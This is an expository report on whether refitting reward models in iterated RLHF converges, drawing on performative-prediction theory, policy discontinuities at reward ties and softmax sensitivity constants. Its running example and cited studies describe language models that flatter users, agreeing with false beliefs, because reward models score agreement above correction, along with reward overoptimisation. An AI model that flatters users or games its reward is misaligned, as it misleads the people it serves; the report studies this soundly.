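# Does stronger optimization make behaviour more sensitive to small changes in reward?

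## Why does refitting a reward model depend on how sharply behaviour responds to it?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs as a proxy for what people want. Developers of language models use one because people cannot judge every answer produced during training. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. The result is a policy, which is a rule (usually a probability distribution) for choosing an output for each prompt.

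A policy trained in this way gives different answers from the ones people compared, so the reward model then scores answers unlike its own data and is often wrong about them. A common remedy is a refitting loop, in which developers sample pairs of answers from the newest policy, collect preferences over them, fit the reward model again and train the policy against the new version. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out this process step by step. Ideally the loop settles, so that after some number of rounds refitting produces the same reward model as before. Whether it settles depends a good deal on how much the policy changes when the reward model changes a little.

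### An honest answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user asks a question that rests on a false belief. The system can correct the belief (the honest answer) or go along with it (the flattering answer). Let θ be the reward model's score for the flattering answer minus its score for the honest one, and let p(θ) be the probability that a policy trained against this reward model gives the flattering answer. A good reward model would have a negative θ, but suppose the first fit makes it slightly positive.

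Reward models can score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

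The human data behind such reward models lean only modestly towards flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three preference datasets, and it was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. So the example describes what happens on some prompts with some data, not a general rule about raters.

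Now run the loop. Suppose the reward model is crude, and one bonus θ has to cover many prompts. While the policy is mostly honest, the little flattery in the data is of the harmless kind, raters like it, and the next fit raises θ. The new policy flatters widely, including about things that matter. Raters mark those answers down, and the fit after that lowers θ. The raters' standards stayed the same throughout; only the mix of answers in front of them changed. (A reward model flexible enough to represent every judgement exactly, with unlimited data on every kind of answer, would come out the same whichever policy had supplied the answers, and the loop would be over after one refit. Real reward models are limited on both counts.)

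If p(θ) changes gradually with θ, each correction overshoots a little less than the one before. But if a tiny change in θ can move p(θ) from near 0 to near 1, each refit corrects for a rate of behaviour that no longer holds after the next training run.

### The loop as performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of models whose use changes the data they are supposed to fit. In its opening example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone gaming the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system whose drivers all take the route it predicts to be fastest, and congest it.

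The central concept is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. For a reward model, D(θ) covers training a policy against θ, sampling its answers and collecting judgements of them. Wolf and colleagues interpret D(θ) this way in an appendix. The responder is whatever turns the reward model into behaviour, whether a training run, a search procedure or a population of people.

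The map depends only on the current θ, so the same θ must produce the same data whenever it is used. In RLHF, this roughly means that every round restarts training from the same initial policy. The basic theory also assumes that each refit uses only the newest data. Developers who continue from the last policy, or who pool the comparisons from all rounds, are running a somewhat different loop.

One refit takes θ to G(θ), the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ), where the loss measures how badly the model fits a data point. A stable point is a θ that is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so refitting leaves it unchanged and G(θ) = θ.

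A stable point can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. In the running example, if the policy always flatters, raters choose between two flattering answers, and their choices give no evidence that θ is too high. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, every stable point lies close to the θ with the lowest loss on the data that θ produces, within a distance proportional to how strongly the data respond to θ. But low loss here only means predicting raters' choices well on the answers they see.

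### Measuring how sharply behaviour responds

Refitting is not guaranteed to settle unless D(θ) is restricted in some way. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a toy model that predicts a single number, using a parameter θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is less. No stable point exists, so refitting makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

The restriction they chose is a Lipschitz condition. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input that the function can show; a function that jumps has no finite one. Here the input is θ and the output is a whole distribution, so the definition needs a distance between distributions. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, or earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand: W₁ is the least average distance the sand has to travel to turn one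 pile into the other. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of parameter settings,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖.

The smallest ε that works is the sensitivity of the map.

Suppose a policy can give either an honest or a flattering answer, that the two count as one unit apart, and that we look only at which answer it gives. If raising θ by 0.1 moves the probability of flattery from 0.30 to 0.45, then 0.15 of the probability moves one unit, so W₁ is 0.15 and ε is at least 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. Here W₁ equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. In general, if no two outcomes are more than d apart, W₁ is at most d times the total variation distance. A bound on how far a policy's probabilities can move therefore gives a bound on ε, provided that the raters' judgement of a given answer stays fixed.

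### The convergence theorem

Two properties of the fitting loss enter as well. Strong convexity, μ, measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum: a large μ means a narrow bowl with a well-defined bottom. Joint smoothness, L, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < μ/L, there is exactly one stable point and refitting converges to it from any start. (Their paper writes γ for μ and β for L.)

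The argument compares two refits, one on data from D(θ) and one on data from D(θ′).

1. Each refit finds the bottom of a bowl. At G(θ′), the bottom of the bowl for D(θ′), the slope of that bowl is zero.
2. The bowl for D(θ) has nearly the same slope at that place. The data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ in W₁, and each unit of movement in the data changes the slope by at most L, so the slope there is at most εL‖θ − θ′‖.
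3. Strong convexity makes the slope at a distance d from the bottom at least μd. Since G(θ) is the bottom of the bowl for D(θ), the slope at G(θ′) is at least μ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
4. Putting the two bounds together and dividing by μ gives ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/μ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

Now let θ′ be the stable point, which refitting leaves unchanged. Each round of refitting multiplies the distance to θ′ by at most εL/μ. If that ratio is below 1, refitting shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable point, and repeated refitting converges to it.

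In an example from the paper's appendix, the model predicts a single number θ with squared loss, and the true outcome is 1 + εθ, so each refit replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For this loss, L equals μ, so the ratio is ε. The values below, calculated for this report, start from θ = 0.

| Round | θ at ratio 0.5 | Distance to stable point (2) | θ at ratio 1.5 | Distance to stable point (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
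| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 8.125 | 10.125 |

At ratio 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable point to less than a thousandth of its original size. At 1.5 a stable point still exists, but the loop moves further from it each round. In the flattery example, a higher bonus leads to a lower one at the next fit. Starting from 0 and repeatedly replacing θ by 1 − 1.5θ gives 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, with ever wider swings. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so a real loop with two answers would end up cycling instead of growing without limit.

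A ratio above 1 removes the guarantee of convergence but does not prove divergence, because ε measures the steepest response anywhere, and the loop may spend little time where the response is that steep. In another example worked out for this report, a refit returns 0.2θ for every θ up to 1, rises with slope 1.5 between 1 and 2, and stays flat at 1.7 beyond that. The ratio is 1.5, yet a loop that starts at 2 moves to 1.7, 1.25, 0.575 and 0.115, and converges to the stable point at 0.

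Perdomo and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated loan applicants who adjust their financial data to get better scores from a credit-scoring model. Besides full refits, they tested a version that takes one gradient step per round, which they had proved converges under a stricter condition. None of their settings met that condition, but the loop still converged for small ε. It diverged for large ε.

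### In what sense the bound is tight

Perdomo and colleagues call their result tight, but only in the sense that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, somebody can construct a case in which refitting fails. The loop in the table is the case for ε ≥ μ/L. At a ratio of exactly 1, it has no stable point, because θ = 1 + θ has no solution. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, later showed that the speed is tight too, by building a problem on which the distance after t rounds shrinks no faster than in proportion to (εL/μ)ᵗ. Both results concern the worst problem that fits the assumptions, so a particular loop may do better, but nobody can improve the threshold without assuming more.

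The assumption about μ is questionable when the model is a reward model. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, refitting can cycle however small ε is, as in the paper's example, which flips between 1 and −1. The standard loss for pairwise comparisons depends only on differences between scores, so it stays flat when a constant is added to every score. A penalty on large parameters fixes this for simple models. For a neural network, the loss is usually not even convex, and the theorem is better read as a description of what makes a loop more or less likely to settle than as a guarantee that it will.

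The condition is easier to meet when some of the data do not respond to the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study the case where a share α of the data comes from a source that the model cannot affect, and the ratio becomes (1 − α)εL/μ. If half of the comparisons came from a fixed pool of old answers, a ratio of 1.5 would drop to 0.75. The drawback is that the stable point would partly fit answers the policy no longer gives.

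### Where ε comes from

μ and L belong to the fitting procedure, and developers can influence them by choosing a loss and a penalty. ε belongs to the responder. In the credit simulation each applicant is a small optimizer, who weighs a better score against a cost that grows with the square of the change in their data. Their best choice is to shift the data by ε times the model's weights, so ε is simply a measure of how cheap it is to move. Halve the cost and ε doubles.

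The simplest optimizing policy is the argmax policy, which always picks an option with the highest reward. A softmax policy picks each option with probability proportional to exp(λ × reward), where λ is called the inverse temperature. A higher λ favours high-reward options more sharply. If flattery scores 0.1 more than honesty, a softmax policy choosing between the two flatters 52% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 50. As λ grows without limit, the softmax policy approaches the argmax policy. RLHF normally includes a penalty, weighted by a KL coefficient τ, for moving away from a reference policy. As Shapira and colleagues set out in different notation, the exact optimum under that penalty multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/τ), so λ = 1/τ. The penalty seems to be the nearest counterpart to the applicants' cost of moving.

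There are reasons to expect refitting to run into trouble when behaviour responds very sharply to the reward model. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, found that perfectly rational, perfectly informed people respond discontinuously to a yes-or-no classifier, while people who respond with some noise produce a smooth aggregate response. Wolf and colleagues state that the map from reward model to answers in RLHF is generally not ε-sensitive, because a small change in the reward model can change the optimal policy a great deal. They do not calculate how much, or for which policies, so they leave open what determines ε when the data come from an optimizer.

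## Why can an exact optimizer's choice jump when the reward barely changes?

An argmax policy always picks the highest-scoring option, however small its lead. Suppose the honest answer scores 0 and the flattering one scores θ. Raising θ from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the probability of flattery from 0 to 1, which is 500 times the change in θ. Moving both values twice as close to 0 doubles this ratio, so no finite ε bounds the ratio for every pair of values, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

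The reward that the policy earns changes far less, from 0 before the switch to 0.001 after it, because the two options are worth almost the same where their scores cross. In much more complicated problems, the best value can also change gradually while the best choice jumps.

### Values change gradually

The standard model for a series of choices is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous step's. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The optimal Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward expected from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards, so the best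 action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies how the optimal policy of an MDP depends on its reward function, with language models in mind. The analysis starts from a standard result: if two reward functions differ by at most h everywhere, their optimal Q-values differ by at most h/(1 − γ). The proof uses the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected highest Q-value in the next state).

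Let D be the largest difference between the two sets of Q-values. The reward term contributes at most h to D. The highest Q-value in the next state can differ by at most D, which discounting reduces to γD. So D ≤ h + γD, which gives D ≤ h/(1 − γ). The constant 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If a whole answer counts as a single choice with nothing after it, γ is 0 and the constant is 1. A long horizon makes the bound loose, but it stays finite, so the Q-values are Lipschitz in the reward.

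### The set of best actions can shrink

The general statement is Berge's maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (Cotrina, Fierro and López, 2026) gives a modern version. Suppose we maximize a continuous function over a set of allowed options, where both may depend on a parameter. If the allowed set is never empty, is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary space) and varies continuously, then the best value is a continuous function of the parameter, but the set of best options is only upper hemicontinuous (also called upper semicontinuous).

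The set of allowed options must stay fixed, because losing an option can make the best value jump. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) describes an agent that can collect a reward of 10 if it outruns a treadmill and otherwise only a reward of 1. When the treadmill becomes slightly too fast for the agent, it loses the first option and the best value drops from 10 to 1. Refitting a reward model changes the scores but not the possible answers, so it does not cause this problem.

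Continuity for a set has two halves, which Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, defines separately:

- A set is upper hemicontinuous at a parameter value if, whenever an open region contains the whole set there, it also contains the whole set at all nearby values.
- A set is lower hemicontinuous if, whenever an open region contains some member of the set there, it contains some member at all nearby values.

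Upper hemicontinuity prevents a small step from adding best options far from all the old ones, but only lower hemicontinuity prevents it from losing old ones. One of Salas's examples amounts to maximizing xy over all y from 0 to 1. The best y is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, and every y is equally good when x = 0. This is the two-answer problem again, with x as θ and y as the probability of flattery. Every policy is optimal at θ = 0, but only one remains optimal after a step in either direction, however small.

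Suppose a sequence of reward functions converges to R, and the best actions under them converge to some action a. Each of those actions scored at least as much as every alternative, and that inequality still holds in the limit, so a is best under R. This is essentially Xu's proof of upper hemicontinuity. Lower hemicontinuity, the other half of continuity, can fail because a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit. An action can be strictly worse than the best one under every reward function in the sequence and still tie for best under R.

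With finitely many options, if every score changes by less than half the reward gap g, no option outside the best set can catch up, so the new best set contains only options from the old one. In an MDP, the relevant gap is between Q-values, and a reward change smaller than (1 − γ)g/2 cannot make a previously suboptimal action optimal (this report's calculation, using the bound above). For γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, this covers changes below 0.0005 per step.

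Cotrina and colleagues extend the theorem to problems where the objective is only an approximation, as it always is when estimated from data. As the approximations improve in a suitable sense, the best values converge to the true best value, and any limit of approximate solutions is a true solution. If several true solutions tie, the theorem doesn't determine which one the limit will be.

### How Xu makes a tied choice jump

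Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀ under a reward function R₀, perhaps along with others, and that the policy picks a₁. One could try to produce a jump by raising the reward for a₂ slightly, but in an MDP this can also affect the value of every state from which the agent can reach that reward, and even the value of a₁ if the agent can return to s₀. Xu avoids having to track these effects by changing the Q-values first and then finding a reward function that produces them.

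1. Take the optimal Q-values Q₀ for R₀ and add a small bump, Q_h = Q₀ + hφ. Here φ is a continuous function with values between 0 and 1, equal to 1 for a₂ in s₀ and to 0 for the other tied actions there.
2. Turn the Bellman equation round to get a reward: R_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, a) − γ × (expected highest Q_h in the next state). By construction Q_h satisfies the Bellman equation for R_h. That equation has only one solution, so these are the optimal Q-values for R_h.
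3. Check the size of the change. The first term on the right has moved by at most h and the second by at most γh, so R_h differs from R₀ by at most (1 + γ)h.
4. Compare the actions in s₀. Now a₂ beats every action that used to tie with it by h, and it still beats all the others. It is the only best action, for every h above 0.

As h approaches 0, R_h converges to R₀. But the policy picks a₂ for every positive h and a₁ at h = 0, so it does not converge to the policy for R₀.

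For text the construction is very simple. A text in progress never returns to an earlier state, and only one token leads to any given text. If the bump covers a₂ in s₀ and nothing else, just two rewards change: the reward for a₂ rises by h, and the reward for the token that led to s₀ falls by γh, which keeps all the earlier values where they were. (This special case is worked here.)

Xu shows that an exact optimizer's policy still jumps if it randomizes over tied actions. If m actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 1/m, a small bump in one action's reward moves all the probability to that action. It gains (m − 1)/m and the others lose the same amount in total, so the total variation distance is (m − 1)/m, which is ½ for two actions and 0.9 for ten. No other way of handling ties removes the jump. With two actions, the policy always takes a₁ on one side of the tie and a₂ on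 the other, so what it does at the tie can't match both sides.

Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously at R₀ if every state has exactly one best action, both under R₀ and under all reward functions close to it. With finitely many states and actions, the best action only needs to be unique under R₀ itself. A small enough change in the reward then cannot close the gap between the best action and the next best in any state, so the optimal policy stays the same. Xu expects uniqueness to fail often in language, where several words or phrases may continue a text equally well, but how often it fails in practice is an empirical question.

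If even one value of θ produces a tie on a fixed share of the prompts, ε is infinite and the convergence theorem does not apply. How much this matters also depends on the size of the jump. If the tied answers are near-paraphrases that raters would judge alike, the data move only a short distance in W₁ when the policy switches. By the same steps that prove the theorem, a jump of size w in the data moves the next refit by at most Lw/μ. A loop with such small jumps might never settle exactly, but the jumps would do little harm. A switch between honesty and flattery could do much more harm.

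### Policies as the corners of a polytope

The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is a linear function on the polytope. Maximizing it is therefore a linear program, and the maximum is always reached at a corner, though sometimes at other points too.

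If the reward function is pictured as an arrow, the best policy is the corner furthest in the arrow's direction. Turning the arrow slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest out. But when the arrow is at right angles to an outer edge, every point on that edge is equally good, and turning the arrow any further makes the corner at the other end the best policy.

Suppose half the prompts are harmless, half are serious, and flattery earns the same bonus θ on both. Flattery scores θ + 0.2 more than honesty on the harmless prompts and θ − 0.3 more on the serious ones. Each policy is a point in a square, with its rate of flattery on harmless prompts along one axis and its rate on serious prompts along the other.

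| Value of θ | Best corner | Average reward above full honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.2 | Honest on both | 0 |
| Between −0.2 and 0.3 | Flattering on harmless prompts only | (θ + 0.2)/2 |
| Above 0.3 | Flattering on both | (2θ − 0.1)/2 |

When θ rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the optimizer switches from never flattering on serious prompts to always flattering on them, while the average reward rises only from 0.245 to 0.26. The fourth corner, flattery on serious prompts alone, is never the best. With many kinds of prompt, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube, and moving θ past one tie may change behaviour on only a small share of the prompts. Overall behaviour then changes sharply only if flattering and not flattering tie at about the same θ for many prompts.

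Karwowski and colleagues draw the polytope for an MDP with two states and two actions, where it is a flat polygon. They optimize a proxy reward, and once the angle between it and the true reward passes a critical size, the optimal policy moves from the lower-left corner to the upper-left one. Ingebrand and colleagues give an even simpler example, a grid world where the reward is a constant times the agent's horizontal position. The agent should go right if the constant is positive and left if it is negative. They describe the relation between rewards and optimal policies as usually piecewise continuous with sparse discontinuities. They grant that one can contrive exceptions but report seeing none in practice.

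The argument so far assumes an exact optimizer. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the mapping from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex. A training run may stop at a local optimum, so it may not move to the new best corner when the reward crosses a boundary.

### What a jump costs

Measured by the reward model, a jump costs almost nothing. Suppose that refitting changes the expected return of every policy by at most d. Let π be the best policy under the old reward model and π′ the best under the new one. Then:

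- π earns at least its old return minus d under the new model.
- Its old return was at least as high as that of π′, because π was the best policy then.
- The old return of π′ was at least its new return minus d.

So under the new model, the old policy π earns at most 2d less than π′, which means its regret δ is at most 2d. In the square, moving θ from 0.29 to 0.31 changes returns by at most 0.02, so the bound is 0.04. The old policy's actual regret is 0.005.

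For an MDP whose rewards change by at most h per step, d is at most h/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most 2h/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, this bound allows a loss of 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total returns at that discount can reach 100. The loss is then at most 2% of the range, although a commenter on *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduces the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, called the bound "horrible".

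But all of these quantities are scores from the reward model, and two policies with nearly equal scores may differ enormously in how well they do what people want. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the 2d argument and its limit in another comment on the blog post. If a proxy is always within d of the true utility, optimizing the proxy comes within 2d of the best achievable utility. He argues that in the well-known failures, the proxy is not even roughly right once behaviour leaves the familiar range. One of his examples is the British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes.

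His point applies directly to jumps. Suppose two policies tie under the reward model, and the model's score for each is within e of its true worth. Switching between them then changes true worth by at most 2e, so a very harmful jump is possible only if the reward model was already badly wrong about at least one of them. The jump doesn't create that error, but it can expose every user to misjudged behaviour that nobody had seen before. The next refit may then switch the policy back.

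Xu formalizes the case where the training reward leaves something out, such as whether an answer follows the requested format. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward but sometimes reaches a state where a tied action would do better on the missing part than the policy does. Then the policy is suboptimal under the complete reward. For the same reason, a small addition to the reward can help a lot. For any tie, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make the preferred action strictly better than its rival. A small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length can do this. Random error in a refit can break a tie just as easily, but it may favour either action.

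### When exact optimization is smooth

Exact optimization does not always produce jumps. Suppose a system chooses an amount a, which can be any number, and maximizes

ra − (c/2)a²,

where r is the reward per unit and c, a positive number, sets how fast the cost grows. The slope r − ca is zero at a = r/c, so this is the best choice. If r rises by 0.01, a rises by 0.01/c. The choice is perfectly optimal every time, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/c. The simulated loan applicants of the previous section, with their quadratic costs, behave in just this way.

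A small change in reward can't make the optimizer's choice jump if the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. If a new reward changes the slope of such an objective by at most s, the best choice moves by at most s/c. The proof is the same as the one that bounds the effect of new data on a refit, with the responder's objective in place of the fitting loss.

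Salas works through Cournot's classic economic model of two firms that sell the same good at a price that falls as total output rises. Each firm's profit is a concave quadratic in its own output, so its best output is a continuous function of its rival's. In an example worked for this report, the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 when nothing is on sale and falls by 1 for each unit sold. A firm's best output is then half the difference between 12 and its rival's output, or zero if the rival produces more than 12. Starting from a rival that produces nothing, two firms that optimize exactly have successive best responses of 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75 and so on, which halve the distance to the equilibrium of 4 each time and so converge to it.

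A continuous range of actions does not prevent jumps unless the objective also has the right curvature. When maximizing xy over y between 0 and 1, the best y jumps from 0 to 1 as x goes from negative to positive. An objective with two separate peaks can also produce a jump, when a small change makes the lower peak the higher one. Even a single peak can be too flat. Maximizing ra − a⁴/4 over a gives the cube root of r, which is continuous but infinitely steep at zero, so raising r from 0 to 0.001 moves a from 0 to 0.1. If the curvature c is tiny, the choice r/c is still smooth in r, but a small change in r can move it almost as abruptly as a jump.

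In the yes-or-no classifiers that Jagadeesan and colleagues studied, a jump can return even though costs are smooth, because the benefit arrives all at once at the decision boundary. An exact optimizer therefore either moves right up to the boundary or does not move at all. If acceptance is worth 1 and moving a distance x costs x², someone 0.99 away moves to the boundary and someone 1.01 away stays put. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite one real case that looks like this. Scores on New York's high school exit exams piled up just above the pass mark while teachers could adjust them during grading, and the discontinuity disappeared after reforms in 2012. They found no such break in credit scores around a common cut-off for loans, which suggests that responding this exactly takes unusually good information and control.

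The best choice can therefore jump only when two separate options can tie and nothing between them is better. Honest and flattering answers are two such options. A policy can mix them in any proportion, but its expected reward is linear in that proportion, so no mixture beats the better of the two. Adding a strictly concave term to the objective, such as a reward for randomness (entropy), can make a mixture the best choice, and Xu proves that the policy is then Lipschitz in the reward.

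## How does temperature set the sensitivity of a softmax policy?

A bonus for randomness turns an argmax policy into a softmax policy. The usual measure of randomness is entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, and log n when n options share it equally. Suppose the optimizer earns 1/λ for each unit of entropy as well as its expected reward, so that it maximizes

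Σ pᵢrᵢ + H(p)/λ.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) gives the solution as pᵢ = exp(λrᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(λrⱼ) over all options. This is the softmax policy with inverse temperature λ.

The quickest proof starts from the answer. Call the softmax policy q. Its formula can be turned round to give rᵢ = (log qᵢ + log Z)/λ, and with this in place of rᵢ the objective becomes

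(log Z)/λ − (1/λ) Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first term is the same for every p. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, which is never negative and equals zero only when p = q. So q is the only maximizer, even when several options tie for the highest reward.

Softmax also describes an optimizer that sees each reward with some random error and always picks the option that looks best. Gao and Pavel recall that if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with a spread proportional to 1/λ, the optimizer picks each option with exactly its softmax probability. At λ = 10 the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.13, so changing a reward by 0.01 seldom changes which option is picked.

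The smoothing lowers expected reward. With n options, the expected reward of a softmax policy is at most (log n)/λ below the best option's reward, which follows from bounds that Gao and Pavel give for (log Z)/λ. For two options at λ = 10, the gap is at most 0.07.

### The reference policy in RLHF

In standard RLHF, the KL penalty takes the place of the entropy bonus. The objective is

expected reward − τ KL(p ‖ ref),

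where KL(p ‖ ref) is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/refᵢ). A lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of this divergence into H(p) + Σ pᵢ log refᵢ. The penalty therefore amounts to an entropy bonus with weight τ, plus a fixed addition of τ log refᵢ to each reward. Putting these adjusted rewards into the softmax formula with λ = 1/τ gives

pᵢ proportional to refᵢ × exp(rᵢ/τ).

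*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) both start from this formula, where each option is a whole response to a prompt. Every response the reference policy might give keeps some probability. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, which is why Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker.

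The term τ log refᵢ stays fixed when the reward model changes, so the reference policy affects where the trained policy is most sensitive to reward but can't lower its maximum sensitivity. In the example of the honest and flattering answers, θ is the flattering answer's lead in reward. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that flatters 1% of the time, the trained policy also flatters 1% of the time at θ = 0, and its rate of flattery rises by only about 0.1 per unit of θ. At θ = 0.46, the higher reward offsets the reference policy's preference for the honest answer, so the two answers are equally likely and the rate rises by 2.5 per unit. If the reference policy chose each answer half the time, the rate would rise by 2.5 per unit at θ = 0 instead.

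Actual training only approximates the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, describes PPO as one approximate optimizer of this objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the largest possible reward gain at each level of KL divergence, using 10,000 samples per prompt from the untrained model. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well below that limit at every level tested. Sampling many responses and keeping the best came close to it. The constants below are for the exact optimum, so a trained policy may be more or less sensitive to changes in reward than they imply.

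### From a change in reward to a change in probability

The logarithm of the softmax formula is log pᵢ = λrᵢ − log Z. If rⱼ rises by a small amount, log Z rises by λpⱼ times that amount. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own reward is therefore λpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and with respect to another option's reward it is −λpᵢpⱼ. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian,

λ(diag(p) − ppᵀ),

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. With a reference policy the Jacobian has the same form.

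If each reward changes by a small amount vᵢ, the Jacobian gives

change in pᵢ ≈ λpᵢ(vᵢ − v̄),

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. An option gains probability only if its reward rises by more than this average. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect at all. For example, let three options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at λ = 10. Raising the first reward by 0.01 gives the first option about 0.025 more probability, of which 0.015 comes from the second option and 0.01 from the third.

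With only two options, the rewards affect the policy only through the gap between them. The slope of p against this gap is λp(1 − p), which peaks at λ/4 when the options are equally likely. In the flattery example, θ is the gap. If the data show only which answer the policy gave, the sensitivity ε is exactly λ/4, or 0.25 at λ = 1 and 12.5 at λ = 50.

### The constant for total variation

With many options, a natural measure of a change in the reward function is h, the largest change in any single reward. Xu proves that the total variation distance between the old and new softmax policies is at most λh/2.

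1. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For small changes in reward it is therefore (λ/2) Σ pᵢ|vᵢ − v̄|.
2. This sum is a convex function of the changes, so it is largest when every reward moves by the full h, either up or down.
3. Let P be the total probability of the options whose rewards rise. Then v̄ is (2P − 1)h. The rising options are 2(1 − P)h above the average and the falling ones are 2Ph below it, so the sum is 4P(1 − P)h.
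4. Since P(1 − P) is never more than ¼, the sum is at most h, and the distance is at most λh/2.
5. A large change in reward is a succession of small ones, and adding up the distances gives the same bound.

The strong concavity argument of the previous section gives the same constant. If the distance between policies is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the entropy bonus has curvature of at least 1/λ. A change of h in the rewards then moves the policy by at most h/(1/λ) = λh, or λh/2 in total variation.

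The factor ¼ in step 4 comes from the most sensitive case, when the rising options hold half the probability. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, so it is the same for a choice between two answers as for a choice among all possible paragraphs of text.

### The constant for Euclidean distance

In Euclidean distance the constant is also λ/2, but for years many papers used λ, a bound that comes from Gao and Pavel. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, the most it can stretch a unit vector is the maximum, over all unit vectors v, of λ times the variance of v under the policy. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Gao and Pavel dropped the subtracted term and bounded the other, which is valid but makes the bound twice as large as it needs to be.

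*Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity* (Dong, 2026) gives a short proof that bounds the full variance. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval of width w is at most w²/4. The entries of a vector of Euclidean length 1 differ by at most √2, so their variance is at most ½.

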